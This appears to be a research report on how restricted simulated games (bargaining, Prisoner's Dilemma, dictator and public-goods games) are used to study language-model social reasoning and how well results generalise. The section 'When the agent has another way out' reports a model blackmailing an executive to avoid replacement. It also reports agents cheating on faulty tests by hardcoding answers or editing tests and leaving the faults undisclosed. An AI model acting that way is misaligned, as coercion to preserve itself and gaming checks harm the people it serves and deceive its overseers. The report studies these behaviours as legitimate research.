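# Restricted simulated environments for studying AI social reasoning, and how far their results predict real-world behaviour

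## What a restricted environment is and why researchers build one

A restricted environment is a simulated setting in which a researcher limits what an AI system can do, how long it can act, what it can say, or how much story surrounds the task. Researchers build these environments to study social reasoning, which includes how AI systems cooperate, bargain, and work out what others know and want. The system under study is usually a language model acting as an *agent*, meaning that it chooses actions in an environment over one or more steps. Most of the environments are based on games from economics, such as an auction with three bidders, a negotiation over a single price, or a choice between cooperating and defecting. These games have little in common with the work that companies now give AI agents, but researchers accept the difference because behaviour in an open-ended setting usually has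 too many possible causes to separate.

### One refusal, several possible causes

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of bargaining by language models, gives the example of a sale in which the seller will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000. Any price between the two limits leaves both sides better off than no deal. Suppose an AI agent is negotiating for the buyer and, after the two sides have exchanged a dozen friendly emails, it rejects the seller's offer of $230,000 and ends the negotiation.

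The emails are consistent with five explanations for why the buyer turned down the offer. It may have made an arithmetic error and calculated that the price was above its limit. It may have misread the seller's email and mistaken a final offer for an opening one, or wrongly believed that the seller would soon drop to $226,000. It could also have understood everything and preferred no deal to an even split, or been following an instruction never to take the first price.

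Each of the five explanations proposes a different *mechanism*, the specific cause of a behaviour that an experiment is designed to isolate. When a researcher tests for one mechanism, the other four are *confounds*, factors that vary along with it and could explain the result instead. Predicting behaviour in other settings depends on knowing which mechanism is responsible, because access to a calculator would correct an arithmetic error but wouldn't change a preference.

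Restricting the setting lets a researcher rule out possible explanations for a result one at a time. To rule out misreading, the researcher can replace the emails with a short list of legal moves (name a price, accept or reject), called the agent's *action space*. *LLM Rationalis?* compares bargaining in natural language with bargaining by alternating offers only. Fixed moves also make outcomes easier to score. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out that in free dialogue, researchers must rely on human annotators or another model's unreliable reading to compute what each side gained, or even to establish that the two sides agreed.

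Researchers can assign the arithmetic to a separate program. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a bargaining framework in which a program outside the model generates the offers and the model writes only the negotiating language. If the deals improve with this change, the model's arithmetic was at least part of the problem.

Wrong beliefs about the other side are harder to study, because a researcher who has two language models negotiate doesn't know either model's true goals. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by scripting the opponent. The simulator draws a secret limit price, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance for a buyer or seller. These and the offers so far determine the probability that the opponent accepts, walks away or makes a given counter-offer. A language model puts the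 opponent's moves into words but doesn't choose them. Because the researchers know the hidden values, they could test agents in three conditions. In the first, agents had to infer the opponent's type; in the second, they received the correct probabilities each round; and in the third, they were told the type. The researchers then compared the agents' earnings with those of a near-optimal policy computed for the same simulator.

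One of their 13 models, GPT-4o-mini, behaved much like the agent in the example. This older, smaller model closed only 52% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, while the other twelve closed more than 93%. Misjudging the opponent explains almost none of its shortfall in earnings, because 98% of the shortfall remained after the researchers revealed the opponent's type (its secret limit, urgency and stance). Claude Opus 4.7 had a much smaller shortfall, which disappeared when it learned the opponent's type, although giving it only the correct probabilities for that type had removed just 1% of the shortfall. Two agents can therefore earn less than they could have for different reasons, which a table of average earnings would not show.

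Instructions are the easiest candidate explanation to test because the researcher writes the whole prompt and can delete a line and run the game again. Habits from training are harder to test because the researcher can't remove them by editing the prompt. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) suggests, for example, that a model whose training rewarded agreeableness may concede too early whatever its prompt contains.

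If none of the explanations above accounts for a refusal, it looks like a preference, unless the refusal never happened. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents divide two goods in free text, and used a program to look for the word that signals acceptance. An early version of the program put the success rate of one small Llama model at 70%. After repairs, a fresh run of 30 negotiations gave 90%. The researchers then read the three remaining failures by hand. In two of them the agents had plainly agreed, once without the required word and once with the word on the wrong line. In the third, the model was confused and had accepted its own proposal, and a number format that the program did not expect made the problem worse. The true rate was about 97%. Thirty negotiations by one small model are thin evidence about how well language models bargain, but they show that errors in a scoring program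 can make a model look more stubborn than it is.

### Three kinds of validity

That episode was a failure of *construct validity*, meaning whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. The recorded "failure to agree" partly reflected models not printing a word in the right place. Similar problems occur outside free text. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first release after a check against the raw responses, and concludes that valid measurement is harder than ranking models. Models with hidden reasoning are especially prone to these problems because they can reach their text limit without any visible sign.

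*Internal validity* is how well a study supports its causal conclusion about the setting it tested. Researchers usually achieve it by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents chose each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as any agent attacked. With two agents, 65% of 80 games ended in an attack. Adding a third agent raised the share to 81.3%. The rules, models and answer format stayed the same, and the wording changed only where a third player required it. Even in games without communication, Chupilkin kept the message field, though no other agent would see what was written there, so that the answer format could not explain a difference between treatments.

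*External validity* is how well a conclusion holds in settings other than the one tested. Chupilkin's design does not show that a third party makes conflict more likely between states or between purchasing agents, and he is careful not to claim this.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The most commonly used restricted environment is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. For every outcome, the game assigns each player a number, called the *payoff*.

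| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, and so does B, so two players who each maximise their own payoff get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game is a *Prisoner's Dilemma* when each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

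Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A player who switches alone from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone goes from 3 to 5. An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome, as it is here, where both players get 1 but would get 3 if both cooperated.

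A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma may defect for two reasons, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call greed and fear. Greed is the wish for a payoff of 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and fear is the wish to avoid a payoff of 0 against a defector. A defection in this game doesn't show which motive was behind it, but small changes to the payoffs can separate the two. In the game called Chicken, defecting against a cooperator still gives the highest payoff, but a player facing a defector does better to cooperate, so greed is the only reason to defect. In Stag Hunt, a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is fear. An agent that defects in Stag Hunt and cooperates in Chicken is therefore probably not greedy, provided that it has understood both games.

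Leibo and colleagues add a condition that matters when the game repeats: twice the payoff for mutual cooperation must exceed the sum of the highest and lowest payoffs. Here 6 exceeds 5, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 that steady cooperators earn. A repeated game also has a *horizon*, which covers both how many rounds it lasts and what the agents know about when it ends. For example, Chupilkin's program stopped every game within ten periods, but he told the agents this in only one of his treatments.

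### From paid volunteers to language models

A payoff table specifies what a player ought to want, but a real person may want something else. Experimental economists met this problem first. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out the standard solution, which is to pay people according to the table. He had developed this method, called *induced value*, in seminars at Purdue University in the 1960s. Suppose an experimenter promises a volunteer $3.50 for the first unit of some meaningless token and $3.00 for the second. At a market price of $3.25, the volunteer should buy one token, gain 25 cents, and stop. In general, a buyer who receives R(q) for q units bought at price p keeps R(q) − pq, and goes on buying until the payment for one more unit falls to p. As long as the buyer prefers more money to less, the experimenter knows the buyer's demand without knowing anything else about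 the buyer's tastes.

Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, acknowledged that laboratory experiments have weak points because people dislike effort, enjoy winning, and care what others receive. He countered the dislike of effort with a small commission on every trade (5 cents in two of the markets he reports), and the concern about what others receive by keeping each person's payments private.

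Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod replaced human players with computer programs, which he invited researchers to submit to a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Its whole strategy was there to read, so researchers didn't have to guess what the player was trying to do or whether it had understood the rules. Later, Leibo and colleagues studied agents that started with no strategy and learned by trial and error over as many as 40 million steps, in games where cooperating takes a whole course of behaviour rather than a single move. For such agents the payoffs are the training signal, so they serve the same purpose as the money in Smith's experiments, arguably more thoroughly.

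Researchers began testing language models in these games in the 2020s. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play against one another, simple human-like strategies and people in repeated games where each player chose between two moves in each round. The models did particularly well in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma family, which reward self-interest.

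One difference between language models and the earlier subjects is that nobody pays the models. The researcher describes the payoffs in a prompt and can't be sure the model will act on them. Chupilkin gives only a ranking of the outcomes, so that the model won't do sums on arbitrary numbers. Smith had already considered human subjects who play for make-believe profits because the instructions ask them to. He thought the practice could be informative, but that its results would depend more on the particular experimenter, the subjects and the complexity of the task. His warning applies to almost all language-model experiments. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) supports it, reporting that models' choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma shift with the wording of the instructions.

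In an auction run by Albayaydh and Zhao, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. The prompt set the item's value to one bidder at 90. One Llama model bid 90 in all 30 auctions, while another did so once and otherwise bid anywhere from 75 to 100. The prompt fixed the stated value but not how each model used it. The bids alone can't show whether the second model had a different goal or failed to see why 90 was best. For this reason, *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), in which three models play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against opponents that defect at random, includes tests of whether a model understands the rules and can read the record of past rounds.

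The other difference is that the model's training data includes text about the games. The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, and Feng and colleagues warn that good play may reflect text seen in training rather than strategic reasoning. Researchers can put a new story around the same payoffs, but this doesn't reliably hide the game, and the new framing can itself change choices. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports on models that played tic-tac-toe under rules rewritten to look like something else. They played about as well as before, and their written reasoning often identified the hidden game from the rules alone. This is decent evidence that they do more than look up memorised positions, but a model that recognises the game can still use what it has memorised about it.

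### Predicting agents and simulating people

Researchers put language models into games for two different purposes, and the same result can be a success for one and a problem for the other. Some researchers want a cheap substitute for human volunteers, so they test whether the models' behaviour agrees with human data. Sun and colleagues cite work by the economist John Horton, who reproduced several classic findings of behavioural economics using language models in place of people. Others study the models themselves, to learn what AI agents will do when they bargain, bid and share resources on someone's behalf.

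*Nicer Than Humans* finds its models at least as cooperative as the typical human player. Researchers simulating people have to treat any extra cooperation as an error to correct, but for those predicting how AI agents behave, the result is useful evidence, if only about those three models, all of them now old. This report is about predicting AI agents, so work on simulated people matters here only where its methods or failures bear on that.

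### What holding things fixed costs

Smith answered critics who found his markets unrealistic by arguing that an experiment should be relevant to its purpose but need not resemble the world. Similarly, the rarity of eclipses doesn't stop physicists from learning from them. Smith also proposed "parallelism", the principle that what holds in the laboratory holds outside it *where similar conditions prevail*. The economists Steven Levitt and John List later stressed how much the principle depends on that condition. Smith himself wrote that only comparison across environments can settle how robust a behavioural law is.

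Holding something fixed keeps it from confounding the result, but it also means the experiment gives no information about what happens when that thing changes. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover some of that information by replacing their invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products, telling the agents what was for sale, and running eleven of the models again. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two versions, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the invented prices. However, the opponent followed the same formula both times. It never went back on an offer, and the rules prevented the agents from doing so. Neither version can show how the ranking would change against an opponent that does go back on offers, or against another language model with aims of its own.

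## Limiting the available actions

A short list of moves lets a program score every choice without interpreting it. It also makes the equilibrium easy to find, because two players with two moves each produce only four outcomes to check.

A researcher can also write every choice as an inequality. If an agent picks X when it could have had Y, it valued X at least as highly as Y. This inference holds only if the agent understood the rules, and only given what it believed at the time.

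### What one defection shows

Take the payoffs from the table above (5, 3, 1 and 0), and suppose A thinks that B will cooperate with probability p. A expects 1 + 4p from defecting and 3p from cooperating, but it may also care about B. Let w be the value A places on one point for B, compared with one point for itself. B can expect 5 − 2p if A cooperates and 1 − p if A defects. Adding w times these amounts to A's own payoffs, A prefers to defect when

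w < (1 + p) / (4 − p)

If A is sure that B will cooperate, it defects whenever w is below 2/3, but if it is sure that B will defect, it defects only when w is below 1/4. A single defection therefore shows that w is below 2/3, and a researcher who wants a tighter limit has to know what A expected. With w fixed at 1/2, for example, A would defect if it expected B to cooperate, but cooperate if it expected B to defect, because giving up 1 point then gives B 4 points. If A misread the table, its choice shows nothing about w.

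In the game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent can either answer its own question, which earns 0.35, or pay a cost k to look up a hidden danger in another agent's task. Scripted partners guarantee that the team succeeds if the agent looks up the danger and fails if it doesn't, so the agent doesn't have to guess what its partners will do. A successful team wins a prize worth 1, of which the agent receives a share α. The agent maximises its own payoff by looking up the danger when α is greater than 0.35 + k. Malenfant varied α and k over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol switched actions very close to the predicted share, with an average error of 0.013.

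Fable 5, by contrast, looked up the danger in 97.9% of the decisions in which doing so lost it points, although it correctly answered every question about which action scored more points. Its written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave the other agent's safety as the reason. This is about the strongest evidence of a preference that a two-option test can provide. Claude Opus 4.8's results are harder to interpret. It looked up the danger in 14.8% of decisions when the loss was only 0.05, but in 46.3% of all decisions that involved a loss, so it must have done so more often when the loss was larger, a pattern that no single threshold fits.

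Malenfant also ran the full game, in which the partner is unscripted and the agent must also post a warning and make a final choice. Fable looked up the danger in 55.6% of cases when doing so carried no penalty and in only 5.6% when the penalty was 0.15, although it had almost always helped in the two-option test. The difference between the tests may come from a change in its beliefs about the partner or from the extra steps, and the comparison can't separate the two.

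### Cooperation without a button

Most real work has no single action called "cooperate", and neither do the two games that Leibo and colleagues built for their learning agents. In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid, and the apples grow back after a delay. Each player has eight actions: four steps, two turns, standing still, and firing a beam. Two hits temporarily remove the rival. Hitting the rival earns nothing, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

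Cooperation in this game is a property of a *policy*, the agent's whole rule for acting on what it sees. Leibo and colleagues measured how often each policy fired the beam. They had to choose one threshold above which a policy counted as defecting and a lower one below which it counted as cooperating, so some policies could fall in between. This made scoring harder than in a two-move game, but it let them see what produced aggression. Agents fired often if they had trained where apples were scarce, and rarely if they had trained where apples were plentiful. Aggression also rose when a hit removed the rival for longer.

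In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both are nearby. To compare the games, Leibo and colleagues played cooperative and defecting policies against each other and entered the average rewards in a two-by-two payoff table. Both games produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, although some versions of Wolfpack were Chicken or Stag Hunt. A researcher who had only the tables would expect similar behaviour in both games.

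But when the agents had larger neural networks, they defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to what is hard to learn in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes skill and picking apples doesn't, whereas in Wolfpack the difficult part is hunting together. No one could have predicted from the payoffs in which game larger networks would increase defection.

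These were tiny networks that learned from scratch, so the results on scarcity provide little direct evidence about language models. The point about difficulty is more general, since an agent may fail to cooperate simply because cooperating is harder. Researchers still develop environments of this type. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a faster set of them and checks that each one really is a dilemma using Schelling diagrams, which plot the payoffs from cooperating and defecting against the number of others who cooperate.

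### How one option changes the others

Removing options can also change what the remaining ones mean. The best-known evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. Usually, more than 60% of people give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money. Many economists took this as a measure of how much people care about others.

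*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested this reading with students at the University of Maryland. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5. In the baseline, dictators could give away any part of the extra $5 in steps of 50 cents. A second group could do the same or take $1 from the other player, and a third could take up to $5. A fourth group had the same options as the third, but everyone had first earned the money in a 30-minute task sorting mail for a charity. Each student took part in only one version.

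| Dictator's options | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Adding the option to take $1 from the other player halved the share of dictators who gave. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference over final amounts. Someone who gives $1 in the baseline prefers $9 for themselves and $6 for the other player to a split of $10 and $5. Both splits are still available when taking is allowed. For fixed preferences to explain the drop, about half of the givers would have to rank $11 and $4 first, $9 and $6 second, and $10 and $5 last.

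List's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that people infer what is expected of them from the available actions. Keeping everything is the most selfish choice when dictators can only give, but giving nothing looks decent when they can also take. His baseline was small, but he notes that the economist Nicholas Bardsley had found much the same in an earlier experiment. Other economists have suggested that the option to take makes dictators feel entitled to the whole sum. The dictators didn't become purely selfish, though, since 66% neither gave nor took when the money was earned.

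A formula from the economics of norms shows how a person with stable preferences can give money when offered one set of options and take it when offered another. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, use a version in which a person who gives c, when the norm is to give a larger amount c*, has utility x − γ(c − c*)², where x is the money the person keeps and γ is how much they mind breaking the norm. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the norm is to give half of the extra $5. The person's best choice is then to give $1.50. If adding an option to take money lowers the norm to giving nothing, the same person takes $1. Niszczota and Antoniou cite work by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber in which changes in norms altered behaviour while people's willingness to follow norms stayed about the same. If there is a stable trait, it would be γ, which can't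 be determined from the amount a person gives under one set of options.

Dictator games for language models often use the baseline menu. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the model states how much of $100 it gives away, as one whole number. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses pots of $5 to $15 and lets the model give any whole-dollar amount. Neither prompt lets the model take money from the recipient. A model that gives half may care about the recipient, or it may have treated a question about how much to give as a request to give something. These explanations predict different behaviour once the menu changes.

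### Forced choice and open response

Researchers often leave out a middle option because models choose it too often. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, first offered models a selfish option, an altruistic option and a balanced one. Every model chose the balanced option every time. He then removed it and gave 24 models 17 two-option scenarios, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. The models chose the altruistic option between 48% and 85% of the time, depending on the model.

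Andric argues that the forced choice reveals preferences that hedging had hidden. The forced choice did separate the models, which the three-option pilot couldn't do. But an agent that handles someone's money will usually be able to give away part of it, so the pilot is better evidence about that agent than the 24-model ranking is. Going by the pilot, all of the models will choose the compromise.

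In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how forcing models to choose affects the way they rank values. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract, and then to choose between actions in dilemmas where those values conflict. When models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, they did so 48% to 100% of the time. With those answers excluded, the abstract ranking predicted forced choices in the dilemmas better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could avoid choosing in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

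Many of the models made too few definite choices to build a reliable ranking from, so that collapse doesn't prove that they have no values. The 0.7 describes models that have to choose, and an agent that can ask its user a question or hand back the decision doesn't have to.

Adding options introduces a new confound, their wording. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and a "reframed" alternative, which changes the terms of the conflict, to 307 two-option dilemmas. People chose one of the additions about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. The 15 language models chose one 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not fully explain the models' gap, but people showed almost no difference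 between the same two sets.

Models also don't take every chance to avoid a decision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) let models flip a coin in dilemmas about who should receive a transplant, and they did so much less often than people did. A model's response to a third option seems to depend on what the option is, so researchers need to test the one the agent will have in actual use.

### When the agent has another way out

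The same problem arises in tests of whether agents will do harm. In the blackmail scenario of Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers deliberately closed off the alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the chief executive and the board were out of reach. This directed misbehaviour into one category, which made models easier to compare. Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs.

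That figure estimates how often the model blackmails someone when it has a motive and its other options appear to have failed. To predict how often it would do so in ordinary use, we would also need to know how often agents face that situation and what they do when other options are open. The experiment measures neither, though Anthropic reports that models generally preferred ethical means when they were available.

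A low rate of harm in a forced choice is more useful for prediction than a high one. An agent that accepts failure when its only alternative is to do harm should also refrain from harm when it has better options, because it can still choose failure, which it has already preferred to harm. This argument assumes that new options don't change how the agent sees the old ones. That assumption failed in List's experiment, so the conclusion is a good presumption but not a certain one.

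A few researchers have tested how agents behave when given an alternative to misbehaving. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) cites her earlier study of ten models in a blackmail scenario, in which a channel for reporting concerns reduced harmful actions from 38.7% to 1.2%. Her newer experiment gave eight models programming problems with faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its code or editing the tests. Gomez varied whether the agent had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority and whether it had a written policy against cheating, with 360 runs in each condition.

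| Share of runs with cheating | No policy | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| **No reporting tool** | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| **Reporting tool** | 15.0% | 5.3% |

The tool reduced cheating, but the prompt that introduced it also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the design can't show how much of the reduction came from the extra option itself. The experiment used only nine problems, and Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more with the tool alone than with neither measure.

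The agents could report the fault in every condition by mentioning it in their submitted answer. Gomez found that they raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of all 1,800 runs, a total that includes a further condition with a one-line instruction against cheating. They mentioned one in the submitted answer in only 11.8%. So the models often noticed the fault but usually didn't report it unless they were told they could. Predicting what an agent will do in use therefore takes more than knowing which actions are available, because the agent may consider only those its prompt mentions.

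## Fixing how long the interaction lasts

A player may cooperate because it cares about the other player or because it expects to meet that player again. To tell these reasons apart, researchers control how long the game lasts. Most studies use a single round, a known number of rounds, or an uncertain end.

A single round rules out retaliation and reputation. With the payoffs used so far (5, 3, 1 and 0), an agent that understands the table and still cooperates must value a point for the other player at least a quarter as much as a point for itself. That inference fails when the game repeats, because a completely selfish agent may also cooperate to protect its later payoffs.

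When agents know the number of rounds, they know that fewer remain after each one and that none remain after the last. A researcher can therefore compare the last round with earlier ones to see how much of the cooperation depended on the prospect of further rounds. The last round still differs from a one-round game, since an agent may be returning an earlier favour.

To make the end of the game uncertain, a program decides at random after every round whether to continue. The agents know the probability of continuing, d, but not which round will be the last. The chances of further play are the same after every round, and the researcher can make future rounds more important by raising d. The game lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average, which is two rounds when d is 0.5 and four when d is 0.75.

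### When retaliation makes cooperation pay

Suppose each player follows the grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other defects and always defecting after that. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), R the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), and P the payoff for mutual defection (1).

A player who keeps cooperating gets R now, R in the next round with probability d, R in the round after that with probability d², and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A player who defects gets T once and then P for as long as the game lasts. Cooperating is at least as good when

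R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and solving for d gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If d is 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 15 points and defection 9. If d is 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25.

Above the threshold, two selfish players can sustain cooperation, but they may not. Mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium at any value of d, so a low cooperation rate doesn't prove that the players reasoned badly. The threshold also assumes an opponent that retaliates. A selfish player should defect against an opponent that always cooperates, whatever the value of d.

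### Reasoning backwards from a known end

If both players know that the game has ten rounds, the threat of retaliation can't sustain cooperation. Nothing follows round ten, so both should defect in it. In round nine, they know that they will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating can't earn them anything later. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both should defect in all ten. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves this for a game in which one agent can give up some of its own payoff to help another. Once defection is certain from the next round on, helping lowers an agent's payoff now and can't raise it later.

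This argument, called *backward induction*, works only if each player is sure that the other will follow it. The economist David Kreps and others showed in the 1980s that a player who thinks the opponent might be playing Tit for Tat can do better by cooperating until near the end.

The players also have to know when the end is. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* corrects a mistake in the first release, which scored cooperation against the prediction for a known end. The games always lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts gave only the number of the current round. The models cooperated in roughly 90% of choices through round 15, which would clearly depart from theory if they had known the length. Since they didn't, cooperating may have been good play. Hiding a fixed limit, as Chupilkin did in most treatments, keeps games comparable in length, but the researcher no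 longer knows what value of d the agents assumed and can't compare their choices with the threshold.

### What people do

In a game with a known end, people usually cooperate at first and stop as the end approaches. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, puts human cooperation in the final round at 10% to 20%. To measure the same pattern in AI agents, *SODE* (2026) records the round in which each agent first defects and checks whether that round comes earlier in successive games. If it does, the agents may be learning to reason backwards from the final round.

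In an experiment published in 2005, the economist Pedro Dal Bó compared games with a known end to games with an uncertain end. Both kinds lasted equally long on average, so that a difference between them would reflect the uncertainty and not the number of rounds. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated the experiment with six language models in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. The table gives the share of choices that were cooperative.

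| Average length | People, known end | People, uncertain end | Models, known end | Models, uncertain end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 rounds | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 rounds | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, which put the threshold at about 0.54. The uncertain game that averaged two rounds (d = 0.5) was just below it, and the one that averaged four (d = 0.75) was well above it. People cooperated more in the longer game, but the models did not.

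The top row is a useful check because a game that continues with probability zero is a one-round game. People treated the two versions alike, while the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about the future triggers cooperation even when there is no future. Almost all of the effect came from two related models, though this is not visible in the six-model average. Claude 3.5 went from 37.5% to 100% and Claude 3.7 from 25% to 62.5%, while the average of the other four stayed at about 9%. The prompt also told every model that it was a UCLA undergraduate, so the results may partly reflect the models' predictions of how a student would play.

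Human cooperation rates also vary between experiments. Affonso cites an average of about 37% cooperation across many one-round experiments, nearly four times the rate Dal Bó found. A model can therefore look more or less cooperative than people, depending on which human figure it is compared with.

### Language models and the last round

Akata and colleagues told the models in every prompt that the game would last ten rounds. GPT-4, now an old model but the strongest of the five they tested, began by cooperating but never cooperated again once the other player had defected, even when that player was a program that defected only in the first round. This looks like the grim trigger strategy, which might suggest that GPT-4 was retaliating strategically.

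GPT-4's other games suggest that it wasn't looking ahead. It cooperated in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperated and scored 80, although defecting in the last round would have raised its score to 82. In further tests it didn't adjust to the final round or to different probabilities that the game would continue. It did become more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

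Repeated rounds also show whether players take turns, which a single round can't. In the game called Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, and people often settle into alternating. Against a program that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even though it correctly predicted the program's moves from round five onwards when the researchers asked it to. When they had it make a prediction before each move, it began to alternate too. They then had 195 people play against GPT-4 with or without this step, and the step made successful coordination more common.

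Newer models differ sharply from one another at the end of a game. Affonso tested 25 models and told them how many rounds they would play. In the tenth and last round, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. The last-round difference between Opus and Gemini would be hard to predict from their average cooperation rates over whole games, which were 71.5% and about 56%.

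Affonso interprets Opus's 57% cooperation rate in round ten as a sign that it treats cooperation as a goal in itself, but concedes that Opus may just not apply backward induction here. Opus cooperated almost always in round one, and its decline to 57% may be unrelated to the game ending. The frontier models faced only scripted opponents, with one game per combination, and Opus mostly copied its opponent's previous move, cooperating 93% of the time after a cooperation and under 5% after a defection. If about 60% of the opponents cooperated in round nine, this copying alone would produce 57% in round ten. Copying can't explain Gemini's drop to zero, which is much better evidence of a response to the last round.

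Even a sudden defection in the last round doesn't prove that a model used backward induction, because descriptions of the game in its training data often mention this pattern. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this by changing the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more. One model, Qwen3-32B, cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, even though defecting could only lower its score, so it was probably repeating a familiar pattern. Researchers who want to show backward induction should therefore check that the model stops defecting in the last round when it has no incentive to defect.

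Bin Tareaf also ran the ordinary ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, on twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. None had an average cooperation rate between 20% and 50%, the range reported for people. Only three cooperated less as the rounds went on, as people do.

A model can also respond to the type of ending without keeping track of where it is in the game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor with fewer tokens. People typically begin by giving about half, and in the human data that Teo used, contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Average contributions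 from the Qwen 2.5 models rose slightly at every model size. The largest instruction-tuned model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain than when it was known. But when Teo told it that the current round was the last, it gave its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings.

Lessons from short games can also mislead agents in longer ones. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a Mixtral agent defected in the last of three known rounds and correctly explained that no later round remained in which others could reciprocate cooperation. The researchers trained agents on a series of such games and concluded that the agents learned to be pessimistic about cooperation in general. One agent applied a lesson from a six-round game without punishment to a ten-round game that allowed it, and decided in the first round that punishing a low contributor wasn't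 worth the cost.

### Changing partners, mediators and contracts

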